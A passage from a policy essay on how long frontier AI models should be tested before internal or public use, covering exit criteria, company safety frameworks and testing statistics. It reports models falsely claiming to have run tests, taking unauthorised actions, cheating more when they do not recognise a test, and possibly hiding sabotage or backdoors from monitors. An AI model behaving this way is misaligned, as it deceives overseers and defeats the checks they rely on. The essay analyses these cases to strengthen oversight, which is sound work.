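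The gap could grow for other reasons. Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a public release requires a lot of work that internal research does not, such as building classifiers, designing products, arranging secure hosting with cloud companies and training the model in skills that only customers want. He expects companies to see less reason to spend time on this work as AI becomes more useful for building AI.

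More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. One option under discussion was to keep such models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If a model were never released, the pre-release period as usually defined would never end, even though the company would be using the model every day.

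### Allowing research only with public models

Brinton proposes that AI companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. He thinks the gap between internal and public models hides progress from the public and intensifies competition between companies. His rule would let companies keep earning money from their best models, and he believes it would preserve the United States' lead over China. He acknowledges that the rule alone would not be enough to control the pace of development.

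Patel would require a model to be in public use for at least 90 days before a company uses it to help build a more capable one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before such use. Patel's main argument is that anyone who does not trust a model with the public should trust it even less to develop the next generation of AI. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, makes the same point by saying that a company should take the smaller risk before the larger one.

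This reasoning is stronger for misalignment than for misuse. If a company cannot rely on a model to be honest with customers, it has little reason to let the model write its successor's training code. Misuse depends more on who has access. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because strangers could have used its hacking skills for attacks. Vetted, monitored staff pose less of that danger, though METR was right that they pose some.

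Patel also argues that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before using a model to build its successor. This is only partly true, because a company needs good classifiers to stop millions of unknown users from getting help with weapons, but may need much less of this protection for its own researchers. Classifiers can also make a model acceptable for public release even though its underlying behaviour is poor, as SecureBio found with a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Screening customers' requests would not reveal whether a model was planting backdoors in training code.

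Another difficulty is what would count as releasing the model. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for research once Fable, the version with more safeguards, was public. He also thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse to do advanced AI research, so that rivals could not use them for it during the wait. But if they refused, months of public use would provide little evidence about how the model behaves when it does that research, which the rule is meant to make safer.

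A more serious objection is that the rule could lead companies to release risky models sooner. A company that delays a release to fix a fault now loses sales but can still use the model for its own work. Under Brinton's rule, it could not use the model either. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release until it judged the safeguards strong enough, and during that time its staff had the productivity gains that Sottiaux described. If the company could have had those gains only by releasing Astra, it would have lost a week of faster research for every extra week of safety work. Managers under competitive pressure would have had another reason to decide the safeguards were good enough.

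Patel replies that he is not asking companies to release every model as soon as they have trained it, and that they should take the time to build safeguards. But nothing in the rule makes them take that time. It would work much better alongside release conditions that a company could not relax on its own. Without such conditions, a rule meant to protect the development of the next model could lead companies to release the current one less carefully.

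annawang's proposal avoids this pressure because it does not make internal use depend on release. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The rule would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait, with an exception for emergencies. The hash would also settle which version the testers had examined.

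These rules would have affected Mythos Preview differently. A rule covering only public release would have let Anthropic's staff use the model from the start. With a ten-day wait, the shortest that annawang considers, they would have started around 5 March instead of 24 February. Brinton's rule would have kept the model out of Anthropic's research altogether, because the company never made it generally available.

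annawang's rule has a cost too. If "safety testing" means only artificial tests, it would postpone the real work in which Anthropic found the worst behaviour. If it includes real work by a small, closely monitored group, the developer could start collecting that evidence during the wait. A regulator would then have to define the limits carefully, or a company could describe almost any internal use as a test.

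The most defensible arrangement is to let only a restricted group do real work with the model at first, under monitoring. The developer would then decide separately whether to allow wider internal use, use in building the next model, and public release. Use in building the next model will be hard to separate from ordinary internal use, because much of the coding at an AI company contributes to future models in some way. The separation is still worth trying for tasks such as producing training data and changing training code, where a fault in one model could carry over into the next.

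Someone also needs the authority to refuse internal use. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's research leaders reviewed the recommendation before staff got the model, and research was one of the activities the model would speed up. A person outside the research team would have less to gain from approving its use. Governments may also have some say. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the European Union's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public.

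## Writing the conditions a model must meet before release

Exit criteria agreed in advance give the person who can refuse a release grounds for doing so. Without them, that person has to weigh a concern against a launch date that colleagues have worked towards for months.

### The parts of an exit criterion

In a usable criterion, the developer specifies a behaviour, a way to measure it, a threshold, the evidence required, the person who decides and the consequence of failure. The developer sets all of these before anyone sees the results.

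Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes reported steps they had not carried out. A developer that wanted to prevent this might write that "the model must be acceptably honest about its work". Staff could then call almost any result acceptable or unacceptable, depending on whether they wanted to release the model. The table below gives a stronger criterion for the same goal, using invented numbers.

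| Part | Stronger version |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model claims to have run a test, read a file or checked a result when it did not |
| Measure | The share of coding sessions whose final report contains such a claim, judged against the log of what the model did |
| Threshold | At most 3 sessions in 3,000 |
| Evidence | Testers use the exact checkpoint due for release and real staff requests that the developer kept out of training. Two reviewers from outside the training team read every suspect session, and a disagreement counts as a failure |
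| Decision | The head of safety testing, who does not report to the research or product teams |
| On failure | The developer does not release the model. It corrects the fault and repeats the test with new requests. After a second failure, the board decides what happens next |

Two people who disagree about whether the model is ready could apply this version and reach the same verdict. It does not settle whether 3,000 sessions are enough, which is a statistical question, and a model that recognises the test might behave better in it than in real use.

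Setting the rules early matters most when the result is close. Suppose the reviewers find five suspect sessions and disagree about two. Without a rule for disputed cases, someone with a launch date to meet will argue for excusing both, and the model will pass. A rule written in advance would settle whether those two sessions count.

The limit on repeat attempts makes a model less likely to pass by luck. A model that makes too many false claims might still have a one-in-five chance of passing any single round. If retraining doesn't change that chance, the model has a 36% chance of passing at least once in two rounds, and about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) in five.

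A precise criterion covers only a narrow range of behavior, so a model could meet it and still have other faults, such as inventing references in a legal brief. A developer therefore needs several criteria and a way to act on faults that none of them describes.

### Google's launch reviews

Software companies have long used written launch conditions. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer et al., 2016), a book by Google engineers, describes the ones used there. In 2004, Google set up a team of launch coordination engineers, who advised product teams and signed off on launches they considered safe. They worked from a checklist that paired questions with actions. If a service stored data permanently, for example, its developers had to set up backups. If users could abuse it, the developers had to limit how much each user could do.

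The team had to justify every question on the list, ideally by pointing to a launch that had gone wrong. Every instruction had to be concrete and practical. The list still tended to grow, and at one point adding a question required a vice president's approval.

Google's reliability engineers run some services on behalf of the teams that built them. Before taking over a service, they conduct a production readiness review, in which they examine how the service is built, how staff monitor it and what happens in an emergency, and work with its developers to fix the weaknesses they find. The reviewers have a strong reason to be thorough, because they will be woken at night if the service fails.

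An AI developer could copy much of this, including the link between each condition and a past incident, the concrete instructions and the named person who signs. The reviewers' incentive would be harder to copy, because the people who approve a model rarely have to deal with the consequences of its faults. Many of Google's questions are also easier to answer than questions about a model. An engineer can confirm in minutes that backups exist, but finding out how often a model lies requires measurement. And a list built from past disasters cannot cover new kinds of disaster, so the developer has to write conditions for the most severe harms before they happen.

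### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had good test results, but there was a doubt about it that none of the company's launch conditions covered. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what went wrong.

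OpenAI's review process at the time included automated tests of a model's personality and its skill at mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also did "vibe checks", which meant spending time talking to the model. Before launch, a model had to pass safety tests, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, but used those results mainly to track progress. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions.

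The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were concerned more about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the automated and A/B test results and decided to launch.

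The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. They changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A longer pre-release period would probably not have prevented this. Another week of the same tests would have produced more good scores, and the testers had already warned OpenAI. OpenAI lacked a measure of sycophancy and a rule for what to do when experts' judgment conflicts with test scores.

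OpenAI later decided that behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and faults of personality, could block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its launch process because a launch had gone wrong, which is also how entries got onto Google's checklist. For some updates, it planned an extra phase in which volunteers would try the model first.

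The commitment to take impressions seriously does not specify how strong an impression has to be. A developer could settle this with a rule about who can delay a launch. For instance, if two of ten experienced testers independently report the same unexplained change, the launch could wait until someone has built a test for it or shown that it is harmless. The testers would not need to prove that the model was dangerous, which they could not have done in April 2025.

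### Release conditions in the safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks contain the closest thing to public exit criteria for frontier models. Nine of the twelve that METR compared in 2025 had capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections. METR noted that there was no consensus on how much risk is acceptable, so each company decides this for itself.

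Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation of its Constitutional Classifiers. This plan is fairly testable, because a tester could run the same attacks against the old and new classifiers and compare how many succeed.

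The part on misalignment is much harder to test. Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in regular risk reports. It recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It acknowledges that people will disagree about which arguments are good enough, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge them.

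Under the same policy, one way a model can reach the threshold for automated research is if AI progress becomes twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, plausibly because of automation. METR's estimates of the recent speed-up at Anthropic were both above and below that figure, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. A numerical threshold like this is of little use unless the developer also specifies how to calculate the speed-up.

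Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach.

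In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomes the 2025 version's attention to misalignment during internal use. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, which makes the framework a weak commitment. The criticism is fair, because two honest reviewers could read the same safeguards report and disagree about whether it meets the standard.

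Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar in form. According to METR's comparison, it had thresholds for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that its developer did not intend, when Anthropic and OpenAI did not list this among the threats their policies covered. DeepMind already held reviews before external launches, and the September 2025 version of the framework added reviews before some large internal deployments. The reviewers assess a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

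| Developer | Most testable condition | Main matter of judgement | Minimum number of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers at least as robust as the first generation | Whether the argument against sabotage is strong | None |
| OpenAI | Whether the model reaches a defined capability level | Whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | None |
| Google DeepMind | Whether the model reaches a defined capability level | Whether the safety case is adequate | None |

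All three developers therefore use fairly specific tests to decide whether a model could be dangerous, but rely on judgement to decide whether it is safe enough to release. None of these release conditions specifies a number of days, so a company could meet them within a week or still not have met them after a year.

Each criterion also has to specify which decision it controls. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to release. A condition on public release would not have affected that use.

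### How OpenAI applied its "Critical" threshold to Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest cybersecurity threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

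OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that Astra "may have" done so. OpenAI had not firmly concluded that Astra had reached that level, but it acted as though the model had. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools.

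This was the right way to treat an unclear result. If a developer restricts a model only after proving that it is dangerous, every inconclusive test counts in favour of release, and a team in a hurry has little reason to run better tests. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement.

During the same weeks, OpenAI adopted a rule with nearly all the parts of a strong criterion: a trigger, a deadline, named teams and a default of stopping when in doubt. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

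OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, outside reviewers for METR assessed how well Anthropic had supported its claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

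Anthropic had built this claim from several smaller ones. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argued that the expected harm from known kinds of misalignment was low, and that its models were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affected their behaviour in every context.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

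Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly light review only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Anthropic's policy allows the argument against sabotage to rest heavily on what models cannot do, at least while the risk is merely plausible. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, even if alignment work goes as well as before. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in capabilities with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

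A developer that argues a model is safe because its capabilities are limited should therefore write down when that argument stops applying. For example, the company could allow itself to release a model on these grounds only if the model fails nearly all attempts at hidden sabotage in a fixed set of tests. If a model succeeds more often, the company would need positive evidence of its alignment, and the pre-release period would have to include time to gather it. Without such a rule, a company could reuse the argument for a newer model to which it no longer applies.

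Safeguards can also be weaker than documented. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. If a condition requires a safeguard, somebody should test the working system shortly before release rather than rely on a record that the safeguard was installed.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

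On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his statement, and Eadicicco (2026) also reports the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI developers need to slow down enough to handle the present stage safely.

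Some coverage confused this pause with a separate delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved pretraining from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

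The delay to pretraining therefore has both a minimum length and a condition for ending it, while the pause on releases has only a condition. A condition suits the pause because nobody knows beforehand how long better classifiers will take. If Anthropic had announced a six-week pause instead, it would have faced pressure to release the models after six weeks, even if the classifiers weren't ready.

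The announcement is about half complete as an exit criterion. It includes the safeguard and the consequence, but the quoted passage contains no test or score, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic met its standard or lowered it. The condition also concerns misuse, so Anthropic could satisfy it without doing any more work on how the models behave on their own. Amodei also announced a restriction more closely related to alignment. Anthropic had limited its own use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

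Anthropic had already used exit criteria for its staff. After Claude models took unauthorised actions, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave pretraining researchers security and safeguard tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old job. The requirement gives the people who most want to resume building products a reason to finish the security work, but also a reason to call it finished too soon, so someone else should check that they have met the criteria.

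### Whether companies will loosen their own criteria

A company that writes its own criteria can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months. After finishing one round three days late, the company lengthened the interval to six months. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed ones.

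In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under the framework that replaced it, OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. According to Fortune (2025), it would even consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. By June, OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology, at which the old rule might have stopped a release.

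The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. The company had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. It now says it cannot promise this alone, because if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin describes the change as abandoning a commitment to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's criticisms and reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

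These examples make the objection strong. Some of the changes may have been improvements, and a company that could never correct a bad criterion would end up testing for the wrong things. But several came when the old rule was already causing difficulty or was about to, which is when a company's judgement of its own rules is least reliable. Anthropic's pause shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay. Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement, but one morning's share price is weak evidence of what would happen during a six-month delay.

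Two rules would make it harder to loosen a criterion. A company could apply changes only to models whose testing has not begun, so that it could not adjust the threshold for a model that had just missed it. Managers who want to release a model that has failed could leave the criterion alone and publish an exception, with their reasons and the name of the person who approved it, so that customers and regulators could count the exceptions.

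An outside body could also hold a dated copy of the criteria and check the results before release. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. METR published this review in May, three months after the model's release, which was too late for it to serve as an exit criterion, though it may improve the next report.

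Anthropic has since given outside evaluators more power to find faults early. Staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request external reviews of risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. These people can see more than the October reviewers could, although Anthropic's leaders still decide whether to release. Outsiders should also judge whether the thresholds are strict enough, because a company could set them so low at the start that it never needs to loosen them.

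California's SB 53 offers some legal support by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and justify material changes to it. But Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet such legal requirements, and keep their main policies voluntary. Calvin criticises Anthropic's compliance document as weaker than its main policy and says it contains nothing binding on internal deployment. A company can then change the stricter conditions in its voluntary policy without changing its legal obligations. A regulator could prevent this by requiring each developer to file the exit criteria for a particular model before testing begins, and making those criteria the conditions for its release.

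## Working out how much testing is needed and how many days it takes

The invented honesty criterion in the previous section allowed a model at most three false reports in 3,000 coding sessions. Whether 3,000 sessions are enough depends on how rare a fault the developer wants to rule out, and the number needed is fairly easy to calculate. Converting that number into days is harder, because adding computers speeds up only part of the work.

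### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare fault

If a model fails each test with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n tests without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 3,000 sessions without a false report support a claim of fewer than one false report per 1,000 sessions.

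If a model just passes, with three false reports, the evidence is weaker than this, and the upper bound on its true rate is about one in 390. A model with a true rate of two in 1,000, twice what the criterion permits, would still pass about 15% of the time, and a model at exactly one in 1,000 would fail about 35% of the time. With 30,000 sessions and a limit of 45 false reports, each of these mistakes would happen less than 5% of the time.

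The same calculation gives the number of tests a developer needs to see a rare behaviour at all. If a model does something once in 500,000 replies, a tester needs 1.5 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 100,000 samples, the chance is only 18%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. At a rate of one in 500,000, the behaviour would occur 2,000 times in every billion replies.

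The samples also have to be independent and typical of real use. A thousand replies to one prompt reveal very little about how the model will respond to the other prompts users write.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because flight-control software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 34 years on 10,000 machines. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish such low rates. They also rejected a common workaround, running several separately written versions of a program and assuming that they fail independently, because nobody could verify that assumption at such low rates either.

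Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining evidence from good engineering practice, records of earlier failures and analysis of a program's structure would help, but not enough to make up for the missing test hours.

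A language model is easier to test in bulk, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A company that serves billions of replies a day could generate 3 billion for testing, though checking them would also be a large job. Longer tasks are much harder to test in such numbers. If each session took ten minutes, 10,000 copies would need nearly six years to complete 3 billion sessions.

Developers can therefore test directly for behaviours that occur once in a few hundred thousand replies. For a catastrophe whose rate must stay below one in a billion, they also need other evidence, for example that the model lacks the ability to cause it or that a monitor would stop it.

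### The cheapest day to stop testing

The rule of three gives the number of tests needed for a chosen failure rate, but it doesn't determine which rate is worth the cost of testing. *Optimum Release Time for Software Systems Based on Reliability and Cost Criteria* (Okumoto and Goel, 1980) addresses this by weighing the cost of further testing against the cost of faults that reach users.

Testers find many faults at first and fewer later, because fewer remain. Suppose a program contains *a* faults and testers find the remaining ones at a rate *b* per day. By day t they will have found, on average,

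a(1 − e^(−bt))

faults, and a·e^(−bt) will remain. A log of failures is enough to estimate both numbers. With the record used as an example in the first section (20 failures in the first 50 hours and 5 in the next 50), the fitted curve implies about 27 faults in total, with fewer than two still to find.

Now let C1 be the cost of a fault met in testing, C2 the cost of a fault met in use and C3 the cost of a day of testing. If the developer releases the program on day T and users eventually meet every fault that remains, the expected total cost is

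C1·a(1 − e^(−bT)) + C2·a·e^(−bT) + C3·T.

One more day of testing costs C3. It uncovers about ab·e^(−bT) faults, and each of these saves C2 − C1, because the developer deals with it before users meet it. Testing is worth continuing as long as a day's savings exceed a day's cost. The cheapest time to stop is when the two are equal:

T = (1/b) ln(ab(C2 − C1)/C3).

If there are 40 faults, the discovery rate is 0.1 per day, each fault caught early saves 50 (in any currency) and each day of testing costs 10, then T is 30 days and two faults remain. On day 30, testers are finding about one fault every five days, so a day of testing saves 10, which equals its cost. The table shows how T changes when one of these numbers changes.

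| Change to the example | Days of testing | Faults left at release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2 |
| Faults in use cost far more (C2 − C1 is 100 times larger) | 76 | 0.02 |
| Each day of delay costs 10 times as much | 7 | 20 |
| The program starts with twice as many faults | 37 | 2 |
| Testers find faults half as fast | 46 | 4 |

Costs affect the number of days only through a logarithm. In this example, a tenfold increase in the harm from a fault adds 23 days, whether the harm rises from 50 to 500 or from 500 to 5,000. This helps when nobody can estimate the harm precisely, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by 23 days, which is tolerable.

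The formula also helps explain why a company and a regulator might disagree about the same model. A company that counts only its own losses might put the saving at 50, while a regulator that also counts harm to other people might put it at 5,000. The company would then stop after 30 days and the regulator after 76. Competition shortens testing, because a rival's launch raises the cost of each day's delay. If that cost rises tenfold, the company would stop after 7 days instead of 30.

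### Where the formula fails for AI models

The estimate of *a* comes from the faults that testers have found, so it covers only the kinds of fault their tests can detect. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI's tests could have stopped finding new faults and still have missed the sycophancy. If the program in the example had five more faults that the tests couldn't detect, the testers' log would look the same, but seven faults would remain on day 30 and about five on day 76.

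Okumoto and Goel assumed that fixing a fault removes it and adds no others. This is roughly true of a small patch to an ordinary program, but retraining adjusts weights that the model uses in all its replies, so correcting one behaviour can disturb another. Clean test results from before retraining are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old one. A developer that needs 1.5 million samples from the version it will release can't start collecting them until it has stopped changing the model.

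Attackers look for faults and tell each other what they find, so a jailbreak that ordinary users would almost never write by chance can become common a day after someone publishes it. The harm a fault does after release therefore depends less on how often it appeared in random tests than on how hard it is for a determined person to find.

The formula also uses one average cost for all faults. If 39 faults are nuisances and one could contribute to thousands of deaths, the average doesn't show the developer the fault that matters most. It would be better to calculate a separate stopping time for each type of harm and use the longest. But testers may never have seen a fault of the most severe types, in which case they have no data to estimate *a* or *b*.

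### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness undermines all of these calculations, and collecting more samples doesn't help, because each additional test may have the same bias.

Anthropic has tried to measure the problem by looking at a model's internal workings. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the company's automated behaviour audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested appears connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

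Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three would put its failure rate below one in 10,000. If the model behaved well in 43% of the tests only because it recognised them, 17,100 informative tests would remain, and the bound would weaken to about one in 5,700. That correction would be manageable, but it is valid only if the other 57% are typical of real use. If the model recognised every test that gave it an opportunity to do serious harm, the 30,000 passes would provide almost no evidence about such harm.

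cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. The criticism is reasonable, since a reader can't correct a test result without knowing which way to correct it.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days on one artificial task and calls the results very tentative.

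OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a bias in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared agents' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use, on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

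Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the test's true purpose or a false one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may explain why Fable 5.2 reacted so strongly to one sentence, which mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour and so revealed part of the purpose, although the two studies used different companies' models.

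A developer could measure the effect for its own tests by running each important one as written, with its true purpose stated, and with a false purpose stated. If the failure rate stays about the same, the result deserves more trust. If it drops from 34% to 7%, the developer should base its decision on the higher figure and look for evidence from real use. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between test results and real use.

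Relying on several kinds of evidence is safer than relying on one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) covers fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing. It discusses evaluation awareness in its section on fixed tests, where the problem is most acute because the scenarios are artificial.

### Forecasting behaviours too rare to see

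Two newer methods partly overcome the limits described above. One extrapolates from a small set of tests to many more uses, and the other makes the tests more like real use.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed the method for extrapolating from small tests. They estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it makes the model misbehave on any one attempt. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved, so a prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in a single trial, even though its elicitation probability is 0.1%.

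Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many replies to the same prompt. They can also calculate how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation. They then apply the statistics of extreme values to the ten prompts with the highest probabilities to predict how high the probability would be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the predicted probability is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A developer could therefore learn from 1,000 prompts, none of which had produced a harmful answer, that a release receiving 100,000 would probably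 include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

Many prompts that each carry a small risk can also create a large risk together. If users send a million prompts and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well, and found that it could be high even when no single prompt reliably produced a dangerous answer.

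The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safeguards wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

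The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although much of this came from probabilities so small that the absolute error hardly mattered. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Even so, a developer that released a model whenever the forecast looked acceptable would be falsely reassured fairly often.

The researchers also tried the method on misaligned behaviour. They gave a Claude model 100,000 different system prompts, like those companies use to adapt a model to their products, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. This is weaker evidence than the chemistry results, because a model's choice between two written options may differ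 from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

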